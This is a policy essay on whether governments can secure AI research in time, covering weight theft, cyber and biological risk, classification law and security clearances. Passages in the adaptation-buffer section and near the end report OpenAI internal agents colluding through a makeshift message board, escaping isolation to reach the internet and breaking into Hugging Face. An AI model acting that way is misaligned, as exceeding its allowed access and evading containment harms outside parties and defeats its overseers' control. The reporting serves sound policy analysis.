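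AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, clarifies that the argument about slow adoption applied to jobs. The argument about deliberate misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Narayanan was less careful in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, where he expected bottlenecks to delay both good and bad effects by decades. The May essay's distinction is more convincing. It also fits the original essay, which left out military AI and treated the theft of a model's weights as a sudden shock for which society should prepare.

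### Theft and hidden progress

A model is worth stealing as soon as its developer has trained it, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives the developer no extra time to secure it. Security added after a theft can't recover the copies. It has to work before the valuable weights exist, which for the first human-level model means before the interval between human-level and superhuman AI begins.

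The deadline for monitoring is also early, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Officials who waited for signs of change in the wider economy would be among the last to know. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people could identify AGI only in retrospect, unlike the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded. They see this as a reason to worry less about the milestone, but it also means that governments cannot count on an obvious signal to start preparing. In their Asterisk statement, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments need the expertise to follow the industry.

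Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not make public, so the gap between Chinese and American AI may be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest.

### Attack and defence at different speeds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own in every major operating system and web browser. A company has to retrain staff and rebuild its procedures to profit from such a model, whereas a criminal needs only access to it and a target.

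Cyber defenders can at least use the same technology, so Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep pace. Just Security argues that Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities is almost as useful for repairing software at scale as for hacking it. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and expect such tools to favour defenders, who can search their own systems before attackers do.

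Installing the repairs remains slow, however, and some old equipment may no longer have a manufacturer to supply them. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, concludes that India must update, modernise or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. The pace of that work depends on budgets and engineers. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes a deluge of newly found vulnerabilities in systems designed for a human pace of thought. Even if AI favours defenders in the long run, there could be a dangerous few years while they catch up.

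Attackers and defenders are much less evenly matched in biology. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a virus and designing a vaccine against it each take six months, and that making the vaccine and giving it to everyone takes another year. If AI cut each design time to a day, the defender would still need about a year, down from 18 months, and the virus would be spreading by itself all that time.

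An attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping biological attacks at the point of purchase, where suppliers screen orders. Those checks, like the factories, have to exist beforehand. Chan and colleagues add that the sequence of advances matters, because models that could help with biological weapons could arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. The sequence could also help governments, since early superhuman hacking would warn them before they faced the danger in other fields.

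### The adaptation buffer

Defenders get some extra time when only one company has a dangerous capability and keeps it away from attackers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic tried to create one with its Mythos model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company withheld the model from the public and gave a version to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities first.

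Anthropic expected tools like Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. That means between autumn 2026 and spring 2028, counting from spring 2026. Competitors moved faster than some had expected. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind, but by May OpenAI had announced models with similar capabilities, according to The Decoder. A participant in Tapestry Networks' *Tapestry Tech Disruption Summary July 2026* (2026) thought it was right to assume that the capability would be broadly available by the end of the year.

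Open models matter most for the length of the buffer, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The Cipher Brief says Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and also gives a broader Epoch estimate of about seven months. These are general comparisons, and a particular skill such as hacking could spread faster or slower than the average.

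Some sceptics think that part of this capability had spread before Anthropic announced it. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, relays a report by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. His staff gave small, cheap open models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had highlighted, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. This was easier than finding the flaws, because the models did not have to search whole operating systems for them. If such models can also do that search, the buffer was shorter than Anthropic believed.

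Competitors can also shorten the buffer by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic tried to guard against this when it later released a model called Fable 5 to the public. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the service passed risky requests to an older model, and at first it did so without telling users whose requests looked like distillation. Stealing a model's weights eliminates the buffer entirely.

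The buffer also does not protect anyone from the first developer's own systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. Before any rival or criminal had a chance to copy them, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information.

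Access to the buffer is also uneven. MP-IDSA warns of an asymmetry between those who can use Mythos and those who cannot. A bank without access may face the attacks at the same time as everyone else, but it starts its repairs later.

If an intelligence explosion made AI progress ten times as fast as today and open models still lagged by four months, the leading developer would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Attackers with open models would be much weaker than the best defenders. But a ministry would still have only four calendar months, which is long enough to repair many known flaws but far too short for a three-year reform.

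### Why armies have longer

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for most military uses of AI, although their essay excludes these. The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months in AI models almost meaningless on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to turn such technology into an advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. A force needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may authorise what, and its officers have to work out new doctrine and train people to follow it. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or field equipment, and an enemy would try to cut the connection.

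A rival has to solve the same problems, so a slow army is in danger only if its rival is faster. The Cipher Brief suggests that China is faster, because it can direct its technology companies to work for the military while Washington needs legislation to do so. Estes likewise thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever uses them first. Hacking units adapt faster than the rest of an army, since much of their equipment is already software.

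Superhuman AI might shorten these delays. The AI Futures Project expects AI laboratories to use it to overcome bottlenecks, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a wider school of thought that expects superintelligence to transform the world very soon after it arrives, much faster than electricity or the internet did. Nobody can test this in advance. A defence ministry that counts on its rivals adapting slowly is assuming that AI will not help them reorganise faster.

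### Four jobs, four deadlines

Some reforms have to be finished long before superhuman AI arrives, and one may have longer. The formula for a timely change is therefore too simple, because it uses that arrival as the deadline for every reform.

| Job | Deadline | Extra time from slow adoption or spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI secrets | Before a developer trains the model worth stealing | None |
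| Know what developers and rivals can do | Before AI research accelerates sharply | None, because companies use new systems internally first |
| Prepare defences against AI attacks | When attackers get the capability, with vaccine factories and screening ready beforehand | About 4 to 24 months after the first developer has it, but none if weights leak or the developer's own systems escape |
| Use AI inside security institutions | When rivals can use it effectively | Probably years, unless a rival adopts it much faster or AI speeds up adoption itself |

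## How quickly can a government change the law, including what counts as secret?

Protecting AI secrets has the earliest deadline of the four jobs, and declaring them state secrets may be slower than it looks. An American official can classify a document in an afternoon, but this power covers only the government's own information, and most of the information an AI company holds does not belong to the government. This limit casts doubt on the LessWrong whistleblower guide's assumption that Washington could make AI secrets state secrets almost at once, without reorganising any AI company.

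### How information becomes an American state secret

The main US rules on classification are in Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An executive order is a presidential instruction to the federal government, so a later president can amend or replace it. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by the director of ISOO, the federal office that oversees classification. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body, spent 2025 looking at structural reform of the system, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

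Classification starts with an official who has original classification authority, which is written permission to declare something secret for the first time. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates have this authority and can delegate it to named subordinates. An Air Force notice of August 2026 put the number of such officials in the hundreds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

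The official then has to check three things about the information:

- The US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had somebody produce it.
- It belongs to one of eight categories. For AI the likeliest is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". A model's ability to break into military networks might also come under the category for the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems.
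- Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official marks the document with the level, the reason, their identity and a date or event that will end the secrecy. An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, and it excludes basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

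None of this involves a waiting period, a vote or a judge. Once the official has decided, other staff can copy the marking onto new documents without original authority of their own. An agency can cover a whole field of work by writing a classification guide that lists which details are secret. A guide for AI research would take some thought, because the agency would have to decide whether the secret was a training method, the code that carries it out or merely the fact that it works.

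### Research that the government does not own

A training method that a company invented with its own money normally fails the ownership test, however dangerous it is. Obama's order repeats the test in its definition of "information", which covers only what the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. The order does not define control, but one clue is its definition of government records, which includes a contractor's records that an agency controls under the terms of a contract, licence or grant. A government lawyer might argue that regulating a company amounts to controlling its research, but under that reading the ownership test would exclude very little.

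A president could amend the order to remove the test. However, executive orders mostly direct the executive branch and make law only in the unusual case where Congress has authorised it, as Government Information Watch's *Fact Sheet 1* explains. The penalties in the present order apply to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A researcher at a company with no such connection has signed no secrecy agreement with the government, and classifying the researcher's work would not obviously create a duty to keep it secret.

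Research that a company produces for the government under contract meets the ownership test for classification. A contractor that creates something that seems to need classifying must protect it immediately and send it to the responsible agency, which must decide within 30 days whether to classify it.

Several frontier developers already work for the Pentagon. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, ExecutiveGov reported. It has also planned to let AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and cleared company staff might in rare cases see it, according to the press report reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

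These agreements do not make a company's other research secret. Suppose a developer trains a general model and then adapts a copy for the Pentagon. The adapted copy and its test results could be classified, while the original weights and the method used to produce them stayed unclassified. The contract could cover those too only if it made the main research programme government work or gave an agency control over its results. A company might accept that in return for money, computing power or help against spies, and willing parties could sign within days. But the government would need an agreement with every frontier developer, because if one refused, much the same research could remain unclassified there.

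President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities but ruled out mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

### Other ways to restrict private research

The House of Representatives report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined three areas in which the federal government had tried to impose secrecy on other people's work: inventions, cryptography and nuclear energy.

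The government's power to classify information goes furthest in nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls and called the protected information Restricted Data (Quist, *Security Classification of Information*, 2002). The category covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that certain nuclear weapons information is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a student working alone. To classify privately generated information under the Department of Energy's *§ 1045.90*, the secretary or deputy secretary must make the decision in writing and notify the public, though the notice need not reveal any details.

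The government tested this power in court in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The Department of Energy sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge blocked publication that March, within weeks of the government's request. In September the government dropped the case because similar material had appeared elsewhere. The case shows that the government can quickly stop one magazine from publishing an idea, but it doesn't show that the government can keep the idea secret. No appeals court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

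Zhang and Henderson think the Act might cover the weights of an open model if anyone could extract bomb designs from them. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only an answer that revealed such a design would be secret. Either way, most AI research is not Restricted Data, including a more efficient way to train models or a model that can hack into banks.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions of every kind, but only if someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The Act therefore does not cover a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret, and a company would have no reason to put its model weights in a patent application.

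Export controls are faster and broader. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. It used such letters in August 2022 to restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. An export can include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which would matter a great deal to AI companies with researchers from many countries. However, the rules don't stop two Americans in the same laboratory from discussing that technology, and they generally don't cover published information.

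A government can withdraw these controls as quickly as it imposes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

Emergency economic powers can also take effect on the day a president uses them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. That power might stop a company from selling its technology to a Chinese laboratory, but it doesn't clearly cover research that stays among Americans, and the Act exempts many informational materials. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for an October 2023 order that required developers of very large models to report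 on their training and security. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

| Route | What it can cover | How soon it can start | Needs a new law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, controls, produces or commissions | The same day | No |
| Contract with a developer | Whatever research the contract includes | When both sides sign | No |
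| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear information, including private work | When somebody creates the information | Only to cover other subjects |
| Patent secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | After an inventor applies and an agency objects | No |
| Export controls | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | The same day, for a single company | No |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings that involve foreign interests | The same day | No |
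| New secrecy law for AI | Private AI research in general, if the courts allow it | Probably more than a year, or weeks after a disaster | Yes |

### When Congress has to act

A president who wants to make private AI research secret without the developers' consent will probably need Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect new powers over AI to need legislation because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They suggest a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, with government agencies deciding which kinds of AI research to classify.

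Even small changes to secrecy law can be slow. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to let his department return some nuclear information to the Restricted Data category. Congress had not acted by January 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists published *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*. Its later *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* reported that Congress would give permission, and the measure became law in January 2013, about 17 months after Chu's request. It adjusted a category that had existed since 1946, whereas a law about AI would have to define a new one while some of the world's richest companies lobbied over the wording.

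Congress can be much faster after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a catastrophe, and doubt this would work against a system more intelligent than people.

A new law also needs detailed rules. In October 1994 Congress gave the president 180 days to establish procedures for access to classified information (*Section 435* of the US Code, 2012). President Clinton signed them in August 1995, almost four months late. Most of Obama's order took effect 180 days after he signed it. If an AI secrecy law took 17 months to pass and its rules took another six, it would take effect almost two years after the first request. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI research would reach ten times its present pace in a year and a half,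 so a government that began when AI fully automated that research would be too late.

The courts could then block the law. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something before it comes out. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Years before a dangerous capability exists, the government would have little evidence of such a threat except forecasts. The threat will be easiest to prove once the capability exists, but by then the research behind it may already have spread.

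Model weights, which are the thing most worth stealing, may be legally easier to restrict than ideas. In one precedent, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated such software as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal district court accepted in 1996 that the licensing rules restrained his speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that programmers read from code that only a machine reads. The decision does not bind other courts, but Mark and Scher infer from this line of cases that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but probably not weights.

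Frontier developers might not challenge a secrecy law in court. They already keep their best methods from competitors, and a law that applied to everybody could suit them. A lawsuit seems more likely to come from a university researcher, a journalist or an employee who wanted to warn the public.

### Can the government classify something after a leak?

The whistleblower guide claimed that Washington could classify leaked information and then prosecute the leaker. Obama's order does allow late classification. An agency can classify a document even after somebody requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that nobody with proper authority has already released it and a senior official takes part in the decision. A leak does not prevent this, because it is not an authorised release. But the ownership test still applies, so a company's internal memo does not become government information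 when an employee sends it to a newspaper.

The guide and its discussion listed four examples, and only one is a clear case of retroactive classification.

That case is Hillary Clinton's emails. In July 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, announced that 110 emails from her private server had contained classified information when they were sent or received. Officials had since classified about 2,000 others as Confidential, though their contents had not been classified at the time. But Clinton had been secretary of state and the emails concerned the government's own business, so they met the ownership test without a broader reading of it.

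Mark Klein's 2006 disclosure is closer to what an AI whistleblower might do, because his documents came from a private company. Klein, a former AT&T technician, gave lawyers papers about a room in which he believed the National Security Agency was copying internet traffic. AT&T asked a court to keep the papers sealed as trade secrets. The government tried to end the lawsuit that used them as evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court. Neither step classified AT&T's papers. If AT&T had built the room for the agency, officials might have argued that the company had produced the information for the government, but that argument would again have depended on a contract.

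The government relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for privacy and physical safety in the lawsuits over photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and, later, other pictures of prisoner abuse. The Act has a separate exemption for material that is "in fact properly classified", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. An appeals court ordered the government to release some of the pictures in September 2008. Congress kept them hidden by passing a special law 13 months later, in October 2009, that let the defence secretary withhold them. In 2026 the Pentagon asked for a far wider power to withhold unclassified records, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

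The remaining example is the Army's investigation of Bowe Bergdahl, a soldier who left his post in Afghanistan in 2009 and became a prisoner of the Taliban. In 2015 his lawyers disputed a protective order that stopped them from publishing material from the file that they described as unclassified. In March 2016 they released the transcript of his interview with the investigator.

The author was therefore mostly wrong about the method, though right that the government often finds a legal way to withhold what it wants to. A leaker could also be at legal risk without the government retroactively classifying anything, since the Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense" even if it is unclassified. Courts have generally asked whether the government itself kept the information closely guarded, so the law is again a poor fit for research that a company did on its own. None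 of the four cases involved a private developer's research, so none shows the government turning such research into a state secret overnight.

### The day after the order

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a secrecy agreement and they need it for their work. Under Obama's order, nobody may take it off official premises without permission, and the computers that hold it must keep unauthorised people out. Contractors need an approved facility as well as approved staff. Vetting people and preparing buildings can take months or years.

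Suppose 1,000 people at an AI company work on a new training method, 100 of them have clearances, and the company signs a contract that makes the method secret. If everyone obeys the rules, the 900 without clearances stop work the next day, and the other 100 may have no approved computers to use. Some of the 900 may never return to the project, because the government normally grants clearances only to American citizens. If everyone carries on as before, the method is no safer than it was before the contract, as the commenter on LessWrong warned.

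*Section 435* normally requires a background investigation before a federal employee can see classified material, but it lets the president make exceptions. In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified material to people who are not eligible to see it, if this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A president who needed to act quickly could use such powers to keep a laboratory running, but this would delay vetting, which is one of the main ways to find a spy.

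A government could avoid most of the disruption by classifying very little at first, such as the weights of one model or the results of its hacking tests. A small team could handle that material in an existing secure building while the other researchers continued their work. But much of the valuable information would remain unclassified, and a spy who learned the training method might be able to reproduce the weights.

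Officials may also find it hard to correct a hasty decision. The panel that hears final appeals over classified documents had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and the Information Security Oversight Office attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines to decide.

### Britain and China

Britain's classification labels (OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET) are administrative policy, so ministers can change them without Parliament. Like the American labels, they apply mainly to the government's own information. Britain relies more on criminal law to protect private secrets. The National Security Act 2023, which Parliament took 14 months to pass, makes it an offence to obtain or pass on certain trade secrets for a foreign power, even if no official has classified them. The United States has had a similar offence since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors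 in both countries can therefore already charge a spy they catch stealing model weights from a company.

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in February 2024, includes science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets, and it does not require the government to own the information. Companies and citizens must protect whatever the authorities declare secret. The government could therefore probably restrict a private laboratory's research without first negotiating a contract, and the laboratory would have little hope of stopping it in court. But on the day of the decision, the laboratory's staff and computers would be no more secure than those of an American company.

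## Why does operational security take years?

After a government declares AI research secret, the company doing the research still has to protect it from theft. The commenter on LessWrong listed about ten steps for this: win agreement, set up a programme, define its scope, reorganise the company, end some foreign collaborations, set up auditing, get security clearances for staff, train them, build secure facilities and computer systems, and fix early faults.

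American officials and contractors have published how long several of the steps take, and their figures mostly support the view that the whole job takes years. The figures also suggest that buildings delay the work longer than background checks do.

### Agreement, paperwork and foreign ties

American companies that do classified work follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program. Officials and contractors can be slow to agree on those rules even when nobody disputes the need for secrecy. At the 18 March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the advisory committee where they discuss the rules, contractors complained that two policies had been in development for over three years, one on sharing information about possible insider threats and the other on clearances for key managers (NISPPAC, 2026). Intelligence officials replied that both were close to being signed. Another contractor wrote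 that it had spent more than a year trying to get the government code it needed to buy a new safe.

An AI company might agree to secrecy quickly if it wanted government money or protection. But it might resist for years if its managers thought secrecy would let a competitor overtake them, so this step has no typical length.

The company then needs a clearance of its own before it can hold classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets companies and people for the Pentagon, checks among other things whether foreigners own or influence the company. In its plan for the coming years, DCSA aims to finish this vetting within 14 days of receiving an application in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. When a company must make changes to reduce a risk, the agency wants them done within 45 days on average. These targets do not show how long companies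 currently wait.

Measured processing time also begins only when the paperwork arrives. Contractors told NISPPAC that one question, about agreements with foreigners, can take a company months to answer because it covers commercial deals unrelated to security. A frontier developer with foreign investors, customers and offices would probably have many agreements to list.

Meanwhile, an agency has to decide which details of the research are secret, and the company has to separate that research from its other work, which means dividing teams that now share code, meetings and computers. The more work they treat as secret, the more people they have to vet and the more rooms they have to secure.

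Replacing foreign researchers could be the most painful part of operational security for an AI company. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claimed in April 2025 that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier developers were Chinese nationals. The government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a company would have to move these researchers to unclassified work and might not find enough equally good people to replace them.

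### Clearing the staff

A Top Secret clearance has three stages. The applicant and the agency start the case, investigators check the applicant's background, and an official decides whether to grant access. Published average processing times differ widely because some cover all three stages and others only the investigation.

| What the figure covers | Average | Period | Cases counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
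| Employees of defence companies, all three stages | 243 days | Latest figure, September 2026 | All |
| High-risk posts across the government, all three stages | 148 days | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% |
| High-risk posts, investigation only | 82 days | April to June 2026 | All |
| High-risk posts, investigation only | 67 days | April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% |

The first figure, 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, matters most for an AI company. DCSA presented it to NISPPAC, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, broke it down into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance, one level lower, took 197 days. The other three figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which counts Top Secret posts as "high risk". The council, which oversees vetting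 reform, wants the three stages to take 75 days in total.

Officials used to leave the slowest tenth of cases out of these averages, which made the system look faster than it was. In March 2026, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) put Secret clearances for company employees at 156 days by the old method. Part of the 41-day increase to 197 days in half a year comes from the change of method rather than from slower vetting.

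The figures have also been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked data on how long clearances took and found that 86% were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. An error of 20% in the 243-day average would be about seven weeks. Officials said they had corrected their method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

Deciding cases is now the slowest stage, partly because DCSA worked through its backlog of investigations and sent officials more finished cases than they could handle. By March 2026, according to NISPPAC, 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were awaiting a decision. A single AI company applying for 3,000 Top Secret clearances could double the Top Secret queue, and several companies might apply at once. Average waits from ordinary times probably understate how long their staff would wait.

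The commenter expected some staff to fail vetting, but 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. However, employers mostly put forward people who have a chance of passing, so a researcher without American citizenship would normally not be put forward at all. An AI company would probably lose many more people to the citizenship rule than to the background check.

Some people can start work sooner. Someone who already holds a clearance can move to another job at the same level within the Pentagon in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council also estimates that about 80% of people who go through vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. That figure covers many jobs that involve no secrets, so a new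 employee who has started work can't necessarily read Top Secret documents.

Access to some intelligence requires a further approval on top of a Top Secret clearance. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that the armed services had failed for over a year to fix the approval process. An Air Force pilot scheme has cut approval times by 60 to 80%, so some of the delay comes from habit and could disappear if other services copied the scheme.

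### Training, rooms and computers

Formal training is quick. Contractors have designed a one-hour course on insider threats that DCSA accepts in place of its own five-hour one. Researchers take longer to get used to leaving their phones outside, keeping quiet about their work at lunch and reporting a colleague who asks odd questions. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold recommends continuous training for this reason, along with programmes to detect insider threats and a culture that puts security first.

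Secure rooms take far longer. They need controlled entry, and some need walls and equipment that prevent signals from escaping. Before anyone can use such a room for the most sensitive work, an official has to accredit it by confirming that it meets the standard. An industry representative told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. That range is the contractors' own, not an official average. In their slides, they attributed the delay to a backlog at a single accrediting organisation, so accreditation may be faster elsewhere.

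Computer systems need approval too. For the part of fiscal year 2026 up to that March meeting, DCSA reported that it took an average of 64 days to assess and authorise a classified system, against a limit of 90, and that it had authorised 548 of them. For some kinds of system, though, several other offices have to finish their work before DCSA can begin, so the 64 days may be only the last part of a longer wait. The average may also be a poor guide to how long a data centre full of AI chips would take, because a data centre is much more complex than an office network.

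Companies can avoid some of this work. A pilot programme lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on somebody else's approved systems, and since January 2026 contractors have been able to approve certain storage areas themselves. These options might suit a team that writes secret reports about an AI model, but they seem unlikely to suit one that needs tens of thousands of chips to train a model.

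The claim that operational security takes years is least in doubt for data centres, although they are also the part with the fewest measurements. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that a secure project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and moving that production to the United States would take years. Many other measures would take months to years, especially where engineers still have to invent them. Arnold also expects secure data centres and supply chains to take years, but he relies heavily on that report, so the two should not count as independent estimates.

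Even after a company adopts the required security measures, finding its early mistakes takes time. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of companies that already handled classified information. It documented over 800 violations and over 1,000 unresolved vulnerabilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Many of these contractors have worked under the rules for years. An AI company that had just converted its offices would presumably make more mistakes, which would have to be found before spies could exploit them.

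The government now keeps auditing people after they receive security clearances, using continuous automated searches of records, and about 984,000 company employees are enrolled. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors told officials that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that nobody can tell them how long it will take to resolve. Such delays would affect an AI laboratory that reassigns researchers every few weeks more than they affect a shipyard.

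### RAND's five levels

How long this takes depends on which attackers the company wants to keep out. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 should also stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand those agencies even when stealing the weights is one of their highest priorities.

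A developer at level 5 would keep its weights on isolated computers with tightly limited outside connections and let very few people access them. It would also need specially secured hardware, strict checks on its suppliers, strong physical protection and regular break-in tests by skilled teams. RAND judged that no developer could reach this level at the time, and expected that doing so would require years of further investment and help from the national security agencies.

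RAND's security levels and the government's rules for secrets are separate standards. A company could clear every employee and accredit every room but still fall short of level 5, because a patient foreign intelligence service might get in through a supplier. It is also possible to protect model weights well without holding any classified information. A government therefore can't rely only on the date of the last clearance to judge when a laboratory will be safe from a rival state.

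### Where frontier developers stand

The public evidence on developers' security is thin and comes mostly from critics and the companies themselves. The most alarming report, by Gladstone, drew on conversations with more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that the Chinese state had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. In earlier interviews, insiders had told Gladstone that states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The report acknowledged that most developers had improved their security since Gladstone's first investigation, but judged the improvements too small.

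These claims deserve some caution because the sources are anonymous, part of the report is redacted, and its authors want the government to do much more. But laboratories and intelligence agencies both have reasons to keep a theft quiet, so the lack of public proof is weak evidence that no theft occurred. A former OpenAI researcher gave the authors a different explanation for poor security, which he said was only a guess. He thought the company's leaders understood the danger but expected no serious punishment for weak protection, whereas slowing down to improve it might make them lose the race. If he was right, better advice would not help much, and winning agreement might be the slowest step.

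The newest evidence, from 2026, is mixed. OpenAI said in October that it designs its security to protect against insiders, criminals and nation states. This is a stated aim, and outsiders cannot tell from it which of RAND's levels the company has reached. Less reassuringly, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped earlier in the year. Containing agents is a different task from keeping spies out, but both depend on computers that cannot connect to anything they should not, and OpenAI had failed to ensure this.

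### The alleged recording device

Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, who had worked at the company since July 2025, of hiding a recording device there. Staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, about two days after someone installed it, according to the Justice Department's account in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

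Prosecutors allege that the engineer had used a work tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. They say the engineer went back to the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag that the engineer had left in another room and found a similar device. The FBI arrested the engineer that Friday.

The engineer is charged with attempting to intercept oral communications, not with espionage. The complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

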